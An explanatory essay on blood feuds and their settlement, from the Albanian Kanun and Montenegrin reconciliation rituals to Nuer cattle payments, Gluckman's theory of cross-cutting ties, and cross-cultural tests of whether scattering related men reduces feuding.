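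Durham's examples help to explain the failure. A house might be home to forty or fifty people, so burning it punished many people who had done nothing. The killer could save it if he got back inside and held off the attackers for three days, and people in Berisha pointed out a "very brave man" who had done this three times. He could also invite the head of another group of houses to declare himself master of the place and bring his own men to defend it. If the house did burn, the killer's relatives gave him a sheep or an ox and helped with the fine, because he had cleaned their honour as well as his own. Durham met men who had lost everything three times and were doing fairly well again.

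The elders also had trouble getting relatives to wait for a verdict. A man accused of murder could clear himself by oath if enough members of the tribe, up to twenty-four, swore with him that he was innocent. If the elders could not agree on his guilt, they could hold a new trial. The lord of blood rarely waited for it and instead shot the man he suspected, at the risk of having his own house burned as punishment.

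The threat of a burnt roof would not stop a man who stood to lose more by holding back. *Blood Feuds in contemporary Albania* (2017), by Belgium's asylum office, the CGRS, summarises the anthropologist Diana Gëllçi's argument that a man who lost his honour was socially dead. Durham tells of a Franciscan who threatened a man from Nikaj with hell to stop him from killing his enemy. The man replied that he would rather clean his honour and go there. He killed his enemy, was mortally wounded himself, and refused absolution as he lay dying.

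### Rules that spread a feud

Some rules that protected people in daily life made a feud larger when somebody broke them. If an avenger shot a fugitive who was staying with a third family, the fugitive's kin had a claim, and so did his host, who had no part in the original quarrel. According to Ergaver, the host had to kill whoever violated his hospitality, even a member of his own family. A man could choose to forgive an insult to himself (article 595), but the Kanun classed the protection of guests as a matter of public honour. Hyacinthe Hecquard, a nineteenth-century French consul quoted by Çitaku and colleagues, wrote that highlanders would sooner forgive the killing of a son than of a guest.

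Truces carried the same danger, because if the victim's family killed before a besa ran out, the mediator who had received their promise had to avenge the breach. Jesuit missionaries in the mountains also relied on guarantors, though they disliked the method. According to Oral History Kosovo's *What Jesuit Missionaries Discovered About Blood Feuds and Reconciliation*, a guarantor might kill the man who had broken the besa and so provoke further vengeance. The threat of the mediator's revenge probably made most people keep their word, but carrying it out drew him into a feud.

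Marriage rules were another source of new debts. Families promised their children to each other in infancy or before birth, and Durham later wrote that disputes over women and betrothals caused very many feuds. If a father gave a promised girl to another man, her first betrothed's family was in blood with her family and with her husband's. If she ran away to marry, her own family was also in blood with her husband's, so one marriage started three feuds. A promised girl could refuse the match without bloodshed only by swearing before witnesses to remain a virgin for life.

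People could also use the Kanun to justify violence they already wanted. Mustafa and Young found that Shala families handled feuds very differently, and that rival readings of custom often served as a reason for further killing. Killings within a kin group, which the Kanun treats as a waste of blood, made up 28 per cent of the incidents they recorded, but this was only four cases, all drawn from people's memories. Some families would not talk about feuds they had settled, because a pardoned family that discussed a feud could revive it.

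Kasneci (2026) reports in *Blood-Feuds, Legal Pluralism, and State Authority in Albania* that when feuding returned in the 1990s after decades of communist suppression, no authority in the villages could hold avengers to the old limits, and they went after people whom custom had protected. The immunity of women seems to have lasted better. RFE/RL described a family from Koplik in which the men stayed indoors because of an absent relative's crime, while the women chopped the wood and did the shopping.

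## Keeping count and closing the account in Montenegro

The Montenegrins, neighbours of the northern Albanian tribes, feuded under many of the same rules and left better records of how their feuds ended. In 1431 men from Luštica and Grbalj came before the authorities in the coastal town of Kotor, then under Venetian rule, to confirm a peace they had already made. Ergaver found in the notaries' registers that they exchanged a kiss and agreed that anyone who broke the peace would pay 200 ducats. Similar agreements survive from the next four centuries.

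Such settlements belong to what Christopher Boehm called the endgame of a feud. According to Crable's *Anthropologist Christopher Boehm explored human conflict and moral origins*, Boehm first became interested in the Montenegrins while serving with the US Army in Germany. His book *Blood Revenge* (1984) combines what elders told him in the 1960s with older written accounts, some by people who had watched enemies make peace.

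### From a quarrel to a killing

Many feuds began with something small. Men from different tribes met by chance, traded insults and came to blows, or one clan's animals got into another clan's field. Damage by livestock called for compensation, but what happened next depended on how many men and how much wealth each clan had. *Blood Feud as Gift Exchange* (Darovec, 2017) retells a nineteenth-century case, used by Boehm, that began with a fight between little boys. Their mothers stepped in, one woman attacked another, and the men of the two clans began killing each other.

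A death brought the duty of *osveta*, or revenge. *Blood Feuds in Montenegro*, a 1955 newspaper report, describes how the oldest woman of the family kept the dead man's bloodstained shirt, brought it out at weddings and on holidays, and told the men that they had yet to avenge their brother. The community despised a family that did not vow revenge. In one case near the Albanian border, a lorry accidentally ran over and killed one of ten brothers. The police found that the driver was not to blame, but the family took the shirt and vowed revenge.

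Custom was supposed to prevent people from avenging accidents. Ergaver notes that Montenegrins considered such revenge dishonourable, and that a dying man would tell his relatives how he had been wounded so that they would not take revenge if it was an accident.

Avengers usually killed an influential or physically strong man from the killer's side, who did not have to be the killer himself. Killing a woman, a child or an old person brought dishonour. Darovec reports that Montenegrins, like several other feuding peoples, often thought it honourable to kill two men in return for one. This satisfied the avengers' honour but left them owing a life.

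After a killing, the killer's clan shut itself indoors for at least a day to show that it feared revenge, and failing to do so insulted the victim's clan. An avenger might then need months to find his chance, which gave the chieftains time to intervene.

### Asking for peace

The killer's clan could not ask for peace directly, because every man in it was a possible target. Chieftains went to the dead man's house instead, or asked chieftains from a third clan to go if they had taken part in the feud themselves. The visitors addressed the head of the house as *kum*, or godfather, and begged him in the name of St John to accept the title. They never used the word "truce". The title described the relationship the two families would have once the feud ended.

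The head of the house could take his time, and other members of his clan also had to agree. In Darovec's account, the killer's side came back on at least three Sundays, and sometimes twelve, with more people each time, until more than a hundred might be pleading outside the house. This stage alone could last a year.

Women often came too, carrying babies in cradles. The babies stood for the godchildren who would link the two clans. Ergaver adds that they showed the killer's clan had enough children to survive a longer feud.

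If pleading failed, the killer's side might get one of its women into the home of the victim's family, where she would chain herself to the fireplace. Removing her by force would have been dishonourable, so the head of the house had to accept her as a guest and begin negotiations. This let a family that wanted peace agree to it without looking weak, and put heavy pressure on a family that did not want it.

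The two sides then swore a truce, with a guarantor who promised to kill whoever broke it. Some truces had fixed dates. In 1740 the Paštrovići, a group of clans on the Venetian coast, and their neighbours the Maine agreed to leave each other alone from late January until 26 October and set a fine for anyone who broke the truce.

### What the judges counted

During the truce each side chose half of a panel of judges, called *kmeti*. The panel might have six or twelve members, but for a killing or a severe wound it usually had twenty-four. With equal numbers, neither side could outvote the other. The judges questioned both parties and could decide that the victim was partly to blame. They often met on a Sunday after mass, when the whole community could watch.

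Settling a feud required a common measure for deaths and wounds. One tariff used a unit called a "blood", counting a killing as twelve bloods and a wound as up to eight. Each blood was worth ten zecchins (Venetian gold coins), so a killing cost 120 zecchins, which Darovec compares to the price of a wealthy house in a Venetian town. Vialla de Sommières, a French colonel who published a book on Montenegro in 1820, wrote that a chieftain or priest counted sevenfold, which would come to 840 zecchins.

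The judges set the losses on each side against each other, and the side that had done more harm paid the difference. In the feud that began with the little boys, the clans disagreed about the count. The clan that had lost more men threatened the other, which angrily replied that it was itself owed "for one dead head and two wounded". If both wounds were as serious as the tariff allowed, that claim came to 28 bloods, or 280 zecchins. But the clan that made the claim had killed two men, more than it had lost, so it had to plead for peace.

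A settlement of February 1643 between the Paštrovići and several Montenegrin communities shows the accounting in more detail. The dispute began in the late 1570s, when the Maine sold the Paštrovići some land and then contested the sale. Ottoman judges repeatedly confirmed that the Paštrovići owned it, but by then people had died, and the rulings did not address the deaths. After a Venetian governor mediated, a commission redrew the boundary. A panel of chieftains, Kotor nobles and Ottoman officials then dealt with the dead and wounded. Ergaver reports the amounts below in perper, an old Serbian unit of account.

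| Harm | Who had to pay | Perper | Sworn brotherhoods | Godfatherhoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing of Stiepo Lučin of the Paštrovići | Montenegrins | 900 | 4 | 24 |
| Wounds of Vukac Davidović of the Paštrovići | Montenegrins | 150 | – | – |
| Killing of the wife of Captain Nikola Ivanov of Ljubotinj | Paštrovići | 600 | 4 | 24 |
| One wounded man on each side | Neither | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A quarrel between two other men | Neither | 0 | 1 | 2 |

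The Montenegrins owed 1,050 perper and the Paštrovići owed 600, a difference of 450. Whether they exchanged the full sums or only the difference is unclear. This matters because settling the balance between two groups does not necessarily compensate each bereaved family. If the captain's side paid only the difference, he would have got nothing for his wife unless his own people made it up to him.

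The commission and the judges were entitled to a third of the payments. Their share of the full 1,650 perper was 550, more than the difference between the two sides. This gave the commission and judges a good reason to reach a settlement, but perhaps not to keep the payments low. The parties were to pay in three equal instalments, beginning at Easter. They also had to form 11 brotherhoods and 52 godfatherhoods, so that many people on each side would soon have sworn kin on the other.

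Ergaver thinks official rulings failed in feuds like the one between the Njeguši and the village of Špiljari because they dealt only with the land. The Njeguši, a clan in the hills above Kotor, kept raiding Špiljari after the sultan ordered them to stop, apparently because nobody had compensated them for their dead and wounded. In 1620 they gave up their claims for these losses, in effect accepting the damage from their raids as compensation.

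Sometimes little was left to pay. In the Brčeli tribe in 1829, the judges offset a killing against the one that had avenged it and charged only for a wound and some damaged property. One family still had to give a feast for fifty members of the other, plus another man and ten of his friends.

### The crawl

The sum that the judges set did not settle the matter of honour. In the spring of 1890, twenty-four judges met at Višnjevo, in the Grbalj district, to settle the killing of Jovo Zec. They ordered the killer's son, Jovo Bojković, to pay just over 133 zecchins for the death and another 30 to Zec's kin. He also had to feed 300 of Zec's kin, and the two families had to form 12 godfatherhoods and 24 brotherhoods. The Russian ethnographer Pavel Rovinskii described what happened that August, and both Boehm and Ergaver use his account.

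At about seven in the morning, Bojković's relatives arrived at the Zec house, calling out greetings to "the godfather". The women carried babies in cradles, with a silver coin under each baby's head. The dead man's son, also named Jovo Zec, picked up one baby and kissed it. Bojković then crawled towards him on all fours, barefoot and in a single undergarment, with a long rifle hanging from his neck and a judge holding up each end. Zec ran forward to cut the scene short. He took the rifle and said, "First my brother, then my blood-taker, then my brother forever." He asked whether this was the gun that had killed his father and, without waiting for an answer, gave it back. Rovinskii noted that people always used a long gun for this ceremony, even if the killer had used a pistol, because it had a greater effect.

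Darovec regards this humiliation as the most important part of the compensation. A killing shamed the victim's family, and money alone could not undo the shame, so the killer or his representative had to take on some of it in public. Montenegrins did not necessarily see it that way. In the 1870s the legal scholar Valtazar Bogišić asked people in Montenegro, Herzegovina and Albania whether reconciliation involved any humiliation. Three of the answers were no, since "these are only honourable people".

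The crawl put pressure on the avenger as well. In the feud that began with the little boys, the killer later recalled that he had crawled less than ten paces when everyone jumped up, took off their caps and joined in his plea. The dead man's brother ran in tears to lift the killer up. The brother would have found it very hard to refuse in front of that crowd.

Some families forgave the debt once they had seen the crawl. In the reconciliation Sommières described, the injured man hesitated for a long time, then pardoned his enemy and gave up his claim to payment. Others accepted the money or weapons and returned them as a gift. These families evidently cared more about having the other side admit the debt than about being paid.

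Parts of the ceremony long outlasted the tribal order. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Balkans Feud* (1936) describes a case near Nikšić in which a boy pulled a knife in a quarrel and killed his fifteen-year-old school friend. Well-known local men brought the families together, and the killer's family walked to the victim's house behind a priest with a cross. They offered godfatherhood, the dead boy's father accepted, and everyone went to the killer's house for a feast.

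### Did feuding resolve anything?

Boehm's main conclusion was that feuding is "a form of active problem solving". Montenegrin farmers and herders had to stay on their land, so they could not move away from a dangerous quarrel. A feud confined the fighting to two groups, and usually one attacked while the other defended, so they rarely met in full force. Custom limited how many people an attack killed and how long the attacks went on. Chieftains and judges could arrange a payment in place of another death.

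He also thought that people did much of this knowingly. They had plenty of reasons to weigh the consequences, since feuding kept herds from their pastures and a tribe that fought itself was less able to fight the Ottomans. A clan that did nothing after a killing would lose its honour and might invite more attacks, but an all-out assault on a neighbouring clan could split the tribe. Killing one man and then listening to mediators was a middle course. When the fight that began with the little boys turned deadly, the rest of the tribe stepped in to stop it.

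Keith Otterbein, an anthropologist who compared feuding across many societies, asked in his review of Boehm's book whether feuding resolves disputes or continues them. Darovec cites the review as a critique of Boehm's functionalism, his tendency to explain a custom by the good it does for the group. Otterbein's own research linked feuding to "fraternal interest groups", related men who live close together. If a man's brothers and cousins live nearby and will readily fight for him, feuds are likely whether or not they solve any problem.

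Boehm's own material gives Otterbein's doubt some support. An avenger who killed two men for one created a new debt. The shirt kept a grievance alive at every family wedding. At Grbalj, the sons had to make peace over what one of their fathers had done.

Boehm's best answer is that he was describing how people managed conflict without necessarily resolving it. He claimed that feuding kept conflicts "within reasonable bounds" compared with open war inside the tribe. Two clans might feud for years and still lose fewer people than in a single battle. His later *Retaliatory Violence in Human Prehistory* (2011) contrasts tribal farmers with earlier hunting bands, where lethal retaliation "had free play" because there were no strong peacemakers. In his view, the farmers developed elaborate rules for feuding because related men stayed together in one place. He agreed that only states brought enough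 control to end feuding.

This is a reasonable answer, but nobody knows how many Montenegrins would have died without the rules. The surviving peace agreements are also a biased sample, because feuds that never ended left none.

Part of the disagreement is over how broadly to define feud. Stanimirović and Divac (2025), in *Blood Feuds in Serbia, Montenegro, and Albania Over the Past Two Centuries*, call *umir*, the peace settlement, the opposite of blood vengeance. Darovec treats vengeance and settlement as parts of one system. If only the killings count as feud, then the mediators and judges resolved the conflict. But Bojković probably would not have crawled across that yard, or paid 163 zecchins, if his family had had nothing to fear from the Zecs.

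### Payment in three other societies

If payment helped enemies live together again in Montenegro, it should do so elsewhere. Fitouchi and Singh tested a version of this idea in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies* (2023). They proposed that punishment in small societies serves mainly to repair the relationship between the offender and the victim, whereas many researchers assume that people punish offenders to uphold the group's rules.

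Their example is a stolen pig. If the thief replaces it, the owner recovers his loss but can't be sure the thief will leave his other pigs alone, so he wants something extra. If he demands too much, the thief may decide the relationship is not worth saving, or may hit back. The two should therefore settle on a payment in proportion to the harm. Outsiders mostly want quiet, so they should put more effort into making peace than into punishing anyone. The Montenegrin settlements look much like this, with a public humiliation added to the payment for the loss.

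The Kiowa, bison hunters of the American Great Plains, provided the first set of cases. In 1935 an ethnographer asked older people about offences from before 1875, when the Kiowa still lived off the reservation. Fitouchi and Singh analysed 91 of them, including 42 cases of adultery or wife-stealing and 10 murders. People with no stake in the dispute punished the offender in only six cases and credibly threatened to in two more. In 34 cases they urged peace or tried to mediate or stop a fight. They did this in 17 of the 23 cases that had turned into a fight, but in only 17 of the 65 that had not.

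One of their methods was to bring a ceremonial pipe to the angrier party. Smoking it was an oath to take no further revenge, and because it involved no judgment about who was right, neither side lost face. Disputants accepted the pipe in 14 of the 17 cases in which someone brought it.

The Kiowa results on payment went against the prediction. Compensation was available, but the Kiowa often preferred to retaliate. Victims received horses or other valuables in 23 cases, and in six more one party refused such a settlement. In 42 cases someone harmed the offender, for instance by killing him, destroying his property or taking his wife away.

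Payment was much more common among the Mentawai, who farm in the rainforest on islands off Sumatra. In 2017, Singh interviewed 95 people there about fines called *tulou*, which often replace what the victim lost and add a penalty. In 302 cases, he found no outsider who had directly punished an offender. Mediators took part in 108 of the 217 cases for which he had this information. In the 42 cases where he could put a price on both the loss and the fine, larger losses led to larger fines, though the size of the loss explained only about a quarter of the variation. Fines were less common when both parties belonged to the same clan. For the third society, the Nuer, Fitouchi and Singh relied on earlier observers' accounts of cattle payments and did no counting of their own.

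These cases are good evidence that outsiders in such societies make peace much more often than they punish. They are weaker evidence that payment restores good relations, because nobody measured how the two parties got on afterwards. We cannot tell from the Kiowa reports whether it did. The Mentawai evidence is an old story about a clan that refused to pay for a pig, along with some remarks in interviews. One man demanded an iron cooking pot worth about a million rupiah after someone cut his rattan palm. He got a coconut tree worth a tenth of that and concluded that the other man was not interested in friendship.

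The most common Mentawai offences, about a third of the cases, were stealing or harming pigs and chickens and stealing bananas, and much less was at stake in them than in a killing. The main analysis left out disputes in which the victim struck back before the two sides exchanged goods, which are the ones most like a Montenegrin feud. Fitouchi and Singh describe one such dispute, in which a man killed a large pig that had burst into a village. The pig's owner killed that man's large male pig in return and went after one of his female pigs, though people disagreed about whether he had succeeded. Mediators then worked out a settlement in which the first pig's owner handed over two pigs, a male and a female, and received one in return.

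## How divided loyalties press people to settle

The Nuer used mediators too, and needed them mainly for killings. Nuer men fought often, and over small things. One of them told Evans-Pritchard that the causes included a goat eating someone's millet and a man borrowing a dance ornament without asking. Men of the same village fought with clubs, because a spear might kill a neighbour and split the community. In fights between villages, they used spears and every adult man joined in, so several people might die before the fight stopped.

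### Sanctuary and the expected refusal

A Nuer man who had killed someone hurried to the home of a leopard-skin chief. The Nuer believed that the dead man's blood had entered the killer's body, and he could not eat or drink until the chief let it out by cutting his arm with a fishing spear. The killer supplied an animal for the chief to sacrifice. He stayed as the chief's guest until the two sides settled, because nobody could shed blood in a chief's homestead. The dead man's kin watched the place and would spear him if he gave them a chance, though they did not look for one very persistently.

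The chief waited some weeks, until the dead man's family had held the mortuary ceremony and tempers had cooled. He found out what cattle the killer's people owned and then asked the dead man's family to accept payment. They usually refused, because honour required them to be obstinate. More distant relatives, who would receive none of the cattle and so had less pride at stake, advised them to give way.

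If they went on refusing, the chief might threaten a curse. He rubbed ashes on the back of an ox and began telling it that many of the family would die if they insisted on revenge. He raised his spear to kill the ox, and one of the family caught his arm and said they would take the cattle. The family declared that they did so only to honour him. Evans-Pritchard, who pieced this together mostly from what Nuer told him, compared it to a game where everyone knows when to be firm and when to yield. The threat let the family give up revenge without seeming to have sold their kinsman.

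The chief had no armed followers, and nobody asked him to judge who was in the right. Without the curse, he might only have been able to threaten not to listen to the two sides when they needed him. In many areas he came from outside the tribe's dominant clan, which made him more acceptable to both sides. He made little or nothing from the work. His fee was two animals, one of which went to a kinsman who helped him, and he usually had to feed the killer for weeks and then give him a cow towards the payment. The Montenegrin judges took a share of the payments they awarded, so they had more to gain from a large settlement than a Nuer chief did.

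In theory the killer's people owed forty to fifty head of cattle. They rarely handed over all the cattle at once, and the debt could run for years. After they had paid about twenty, the families held ceremonies of atonement, and the killer's kin could go about without expecting an ambush. But they were not completely safe until they had paid the rest, and possibly not even then. The dead man's kin often collected the last animals by seizing them in the pastures.

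The dead man's relatives kept part of the herd and used the rest to marry a wife to his name, so that her children would count as his. This is one reason the Nuer did not cancel one death against another, as Montenegrin judges did. If each side had lost a man, each still had to pay, though perhaps only twenty head of cattle, because both ghosts had to be satisfied.

Until the payment and sacrifices were made, the two families could not eat or drink together, or use dishes that the other had used, even in the house of someone unrelated to either. Nuer believed that anyone who broke this rule would die. They said "a bone lies between them", meaning the dead man, and close relatives might keep to the ban for a generation or two after a settlement. A man normally ate in all the homesteads of his village, so the ban quickly made life awkward for neighbours who had nothing to do with the killing.

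### Near and distant enemies

How soon a feud ended depended largely on how far apart the two sides were, both in kinship and on the ground.

If a man killed his father's brother's son, his family still paid, but only about twenty cattle. His uncles and their sons, who would normally have contributed, were now owed the cattle. The matter ended quickly, and people said afterwards, "The feud has been cut behind, we have returned to kinship."

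When the victim was a neighbour, the killer's side often handed over one cow immediately so that the community could stay at peace. If a man speared someone from the next village, his own people sent the wounded man's kin a sheep to sacrifice and the spear, which the kin treated with magic to stop the wound from killing him. If the wounded man died anyway, his kin were likely to accept cattle without much reluctance.

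Settling a feud was much less certain beyond the nearest villages. A Nuer tribe consisted of large sections, which divided into smaller sections and finally into groups of villages. People tried to settle feuds between two such groups, but unsettled ones built up, especially when a single battle had killed several men. Members of different larger sections had few dealings with each other and little reason to listen to a mediator, so the bereaved often waited for the next battle. Between the largest sections, people still said that killers ought to pay, but felt no great need to do it. According to Pospisil's *Feud*, a tribe could split in two if people stopped feeling that they ought to settle at all.

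According to Evans-Pritchard, Nuer were just as angry about a death when a neighbour had caused it, but they had to go on living beside that neighbour. They explained to the dead man's ghost that if kinsmen and neighbours kept taking revenge on each other, nobody would be left alive.

Distance also weakened the threat of force, which Evans-Pritchard thought was the main reason people paid, because an injured man's kin could not easily attack someone who lived far away. Neighbours may therefore have settled because they had ties to preserve, or because the avengers lived nearby. Both were probably true, and the Nuer evidence does not separate them.

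### Gluckman's argument

Evans-Pritchard was more interested in the feuds that did not end. He thought these feuds kept the sections of a tribe distinct, while the possibility of payment kept the tribe from falling apart. In his 1955 essay "The Peace in the Feud", translated into Russian as *Мир в междоусобном противостоянии* (Gluckman, 2011), Gluckman used the same material to explain how people who lived close together avoided fighting.

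The argument begins with the need for neighbouring Nuer groups to be on reasonably good terms. In the rainy season the plain floods and the Nuer live in villages on higher ground, sometimes separated by miles of water. In the driest months they gather with their herds around the few places that still have water, where groups from different villages may share a camp. They may have to drive the cattle across other people's land to get there. Food is often short, and a man who marries has to give about forty cattle to his wife's relatives and may then need help to feed his own family. But Gluckman pointed out that needing good relations with neighbours does not produce them, and that most people in a dispute think they are right.

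The next premise is that men who share a duty of revenge often live apart. One man may quarrel with his brothers and go to live with his mother's brother. Another may grow up in a distant village because his widowed mother moved there to live with a lover, though he still belongs to her dead husband's family. The whole village turns out for a fight, so such a man may have to choose between his neighbours and his agnates. If his agnates have killed one of his neighbours, he is the easiest target for revenge. Gluckman supposed that this danger would push the man's relatives towards a settlement, but acknowledged that this was a guess and that Evans-Pritchard had not mentioned it.

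Marriage divides loyalties further. Some African peoples say of neighbouring groups, "They are our enemies; we marry them." Among the Nuer, a man may not marry a woman of his own clan, or one to whom he can trace kinship within six generations. In a small district, these rules lead each group to marry into nearly all the others.

Suppose people from a man's wife's village kill his cousin. As a relative through the male line, he should help avenge the death. But his wife remains attached to her family and can make his life unpleasant if he fights them. His children can expect help in a crisis from her brother, their maternal uncle. Nuer also believed that a maternal uncle's curse could ruin a young man's cattle, crops and hunting, and prevent him from having sons. The man therefore has good reasons to want his cousin's death settled with cattle. Another cousin, whose wife comes from somewhere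 else, lacks these reasons, though his own mother may come from the killers' village.

Gluckman concluded that a feud with almost any neighbouring group would harm some members of a vengeance group, who therefore press their own side to settle. The leopard-skin chief gives them a way to settle. Customs that divide people in one set of relationships thus help to hold a wider community together. His claim applied only to people who lived fairly near each other. Groups on opposite sides of a tribe could go on fighting because they did not need peace to survive.

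The rules of revenge fit this argument well. According to Evans-Pritchard, avengers could kill the killer's close relatives through the male line, but not the sons of his mother's brother, his mother's sister or his father's sister. These cousins belonged to other lineages, so they were safe themselves but had close relatives in danger.

The argument is less convincing about what people with divided loyalties will do. They may press for peace, but they may also stay at home, which makes a fight smaller without settling the quarrel, or decide that one tie matters more and fight for that side. Even those who press for peace need enough influence over the dead man's nearest kin to change their minds. Among the Nuer, distant relatives had a recognised right to give their opinion, but the close kin had to agree to a settlement.

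Colson (1953), in *Social Control and Vengeance in Plateau Tonga Society*, examined these pressures in an actual killing. The Plateau Tonga, who live in what is now southern Zambia, traced descent through women, so the duty of revenge fell on a man's relatives through his mother, who were scattered across many villages among their in-laws and their fathers' kin. After the killing, ordinary dealings between the two kin groups broke down, even where their members were neighbours or had married each other. The people caught between them had the most to gain from compensation and pressed for it.

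The Tonga case suggests that divided loyalties do not depend on the Nuer system of descent through men. But the Tonga were under British rule, and a court would have treated a revenge killing as murder. So the case is good evidence that people wanted the quarrel to end, but weaker evidence that their wishes alone would have stopped an avenger.

### "A feud never ends"

The Nuer themselves were less hopeful about settlement. They told Evans-Pritchard that "a feud never ends", and that the dead man's relatives always had war in their hearts. Even after the cattle were handed over, the two families avoided each other at dances, where a bump in the crowd could start a fight. The dead man's relatives assured his ghost that they would one day avenge him properly with a spear.

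Cattle paid in place of revenge could still lead to the birth of an avenger. When the dead man's kin used the cattle to marry a wife to his name, they rubbed her with ashes and prayed that she would have a son to avenge him. The Nuer called such a boy *gat ter*, a child of feud.

Evans-Pritchard limited the point to feuds between sections of a tribe. In smaller communities, people settled sooner and were less likely to start feuding again. This fits Gluckman's argument, which was about those smaller communities. But Evans-Pritchard lived among Nuer for a year without hearing anyone bring a case before a mediator or a tribunal. He thought people rarely used the chief for disputes other than killings, and then only when both sides were fairly close neighbours and wanted to settle.

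Homicide settlements could take years, so one year was a short time to observe them, and by then the government was discouraging large fights. The lack of observed cases therefore does not show that Nuer seldom paid compensation.

Emrys Peters thought Gluckman had made feuding sound too much like a route to peace. Among the Bedouin vengeance groups Peters had studied in Cyrenaica, hostilities between some sections went on indefinitely, and a payment only paused them. In *Cohesive Force*, Black-Michaud (1975) extended this view to feuding around the Mediterranean and in the Middle East, which he regarded as essentially interminable. He argued that where people competed for scarce land, water and honour, a lasting hostility could organise their relations and give men a reason to stick together and follow a leader, even if no one settled the feud.

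This disagreement is partly about words and partly about facts. Peters used "feud" only for lasting hostility between groups, which leaves out the quarrels Gluckman described as settled, and "vendetta" for conflicts between individuals, which were usually shorter. On the facts, Gluckman expected ties between neighbours to end a quarrel, but the Bedouin had many ties through marriage and still had lasting feuds.

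In *Feud*, Pospisil reports Gluckman's further claim that feuding unites a larger community because it makes go-betweens necessary. Pospisil himself generalises that feuds last longest where political control is weakest. If so, the societies that most need go-betweens would have the least effective ones.

### Brothers and factions in the Rif

Evans-Pritchard saw Nuer society as a set of branching male lines. Two branches might fight each other, but they would join forces against a third that was more distantly related to both. Anthropologists applied this idea, called the segmentary lineage model, to dozens of societies. *Gellner and Geertz in Morocco* credits Ernest Gellner's *Saints of the Atlas* (1969) with reviving the model after a decade of criticism, but by 2003 the model received little attention.

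David Hart used the segmentary model in a 1976 book to describe feuds among the Aith Waryaghar, a people of the Rif mountains in northern Morocco. In 1989 Henry Munson reexamined Hart's material and argued that the model was irrelevant to it. Hart (1989) conceded in *Rejoinder to Henry Munson, Jr* that Munson was "almost certainly fundamentally correct".

The concession rested partly on a count that Hart made from field notes of 1953 to 1955. Between 1880 and 1920, the Aith Waryaghar fought at least 193 blood feuds. Of these, 122, or 63 per cent, took place inside a single local community, and probably in most cases inside a single lineage. Brothers or half-brothers often led the two sides. They fought over women, or over land, which a father's heirs had to divide. The other 71 feuds were between people from different communities.

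The Imjjat lineage began a feud with a rival lineage and then turned on itself. Its surviving members told Hart that their ancestors could have been the strongest lineage in the region if they had stayed together. They were ashamed of the infighting and believed it was unusual, but Hart concluded that it was closer to the norm.

Hart argued that people in the Rif knew that agnates, relatives through the male line, should stand together, but deliberately broke the rule. He therefore called their behaviour "anti-segmentary", whereas Munson had called it merely unsegmentary. Hart agreed, though, that the most important alliances were factions, called *liff*, which cut through lineages. When local leaders collected fines for murders in the markets, they shared the money according to faction.

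Gluckman's argument could hold even if the lineage model were abandoned. It requires a group with a duty of revenge whose members also have conflicting ties to outsiders, but it doesn't require lineages to combine neatly into larger units. If agnates are more willing to break with their group than the model assumed, outside ties might restrain them more easily.

The Rif evidence is more damaging to Gluckman's account in another way. In his account, a man with in-laws on the other side wants to stop the fight. But each Rif faction gathered allies from outside, often through marriage, so a faction leader could also recruit in-laws to fight. The same marriage might calm a quarrel or widen it, depending on whom the in-laws had come to help.

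The number of feuds inside communities is harder to interpret. On Gluckman's theory, members of the same community had the most ties and the most to lose. But they also had the most to quarrel about, and the Nuer too fought most often within the village or with the next one. To know whether close ties helped limit feuds, we would have to compare the length and death toll of the 122 internal feuds with those of the other 71, and Hart's count does not include those figures.

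### When governments take over compensation

By the time anthropologists arrived, governments were already changing how people settled killings. On the upper Nile, colonial officials set up chiefs' courts that ordered killers to pay. Families had once accepted this payment from a sacred mediator, but now the state imposed it as a penalty. The courts also tended to rule before the families were ready to make peace.

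The Dinka west of the Nile, like their neighbours the Nuer, used compensation to marry a wife to a dead man's name. Over a century, the courts gradually fixed the payment, which stood at thirty-one cattle by the 2000s, while bride prices kept rising. They rose especially after politicians with oil money built up huge herds, and by 2013 a family commonly had to pay between fifty and a hundred cattle for a bride. Compensation could no longer buy the dead man a wife and heirs, and many families felt that it left their duty to him unfulfilled.

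The anthropologist Sharon Hutchinson described a related change among the Nuer. During the civil war of the 1980s, the rebel commander Riek Machar told them that killing in a "government war" did not carry the spiritual danger of a killing at home. A killer who does not fear the dead man's blood has one less reason to go to a chief, and people who do not fear eating with an enemy have one less daily inconvenience pressing them to settle.

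Political leaders could also prevent settlements that families wanted. In 2014, during South Sudan's later civil war, a group of young Nuer killed a Dinka hunter near the front line. The dead man had Nuer relatives through his mother, and his family did not want to lose them. The family crossed into rebel territory to ask for compensation. The local rebel official would not take part in the case, so the chiefs moved the hearing to a secret place and ruled that the killer's side should pay.

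A tie through a mother led people to seek cattle in compensation when they might have sought revenge, which is close to what Gluckman would have predicted. These ties had survived even though the two governments had stopped providing any regular way to act on them. Recent feuding in South Sudan is also a poor guide to how feuds worked before there were governments, because some of the revenge results from how governments changed compensation.

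### Does scattering the men reduce feuding?

If Gluckman was right, societies that scatter related men should have fewer feuds than societies that keep them together. Anthropologists have tested this by comparing societies by where couples live after marriage. Under patrilocal residence, a wife moves to her husband's family, and a man spends his life near his father and brothers. Where husbands move to their wives' families, brothers live apart, among their in-laws.

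In 1960, Thoden van Velzen and van Wetering compared societies without marked social classes. They argued that related men who live together form "power groups", which can quickly mobilise to fight for one of their members. According to *On the emergence of large-scale human social integration* (Grueter and White 2014), they found that the presence of patrilocal power groups was associated with more violence between local kin groups of the same society.

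In a 1965 study of fifty societies, Keith and Charlotte Otterbein found that feuding was more likely in those with fraternal interest groups, which are much the same as power groups. It was most likely where men traced descent through the male line, stayed near their male relatives and had to marry outside the group. Men in such societies have mothers and wives from other groups, as Nuer men do, but those ties were evidently not enough to prevent feuding when brothers and cousins lived side by side.

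Other researchers have tested the effect of marriage directly, with mixed results, and Grueter and White review several of these studies. In 1979, Kang compared feuding in societies whose members had to marry outsiders with feuding in societies whose members married among themselves, and found no support for the idea that marrying out brings peace. Hayano found no pacifying effect of intermarriage among the Tauna Awa of New Guinea. But Kelly found relatively little warfare among hunter-gatherers when more than 60 per cent of marriages were between local communities. Podolefsky suggested that fighting increased in parts of highland New Guinea because marriages between tribes had become less common.

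Grueter and White then ran their own test on a standard sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies, chosen to represent the world's regions and cultures. They compared ratings of how often communities within each society fought each other with ratings for marriage between communities, trade in food, war against outsiders and where couples lived. The marriage scale ran from societies in which at least 90 per cent of people married within their own community to those in which at most 10 per cent did.

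Intermarriage did not help explain which societies had less internal war. The effect of trade fell just short of statistical significance. In the strongest result, communities were more likely to be at peace with each other when they had external enemies and their residence customs did not keep related men together.

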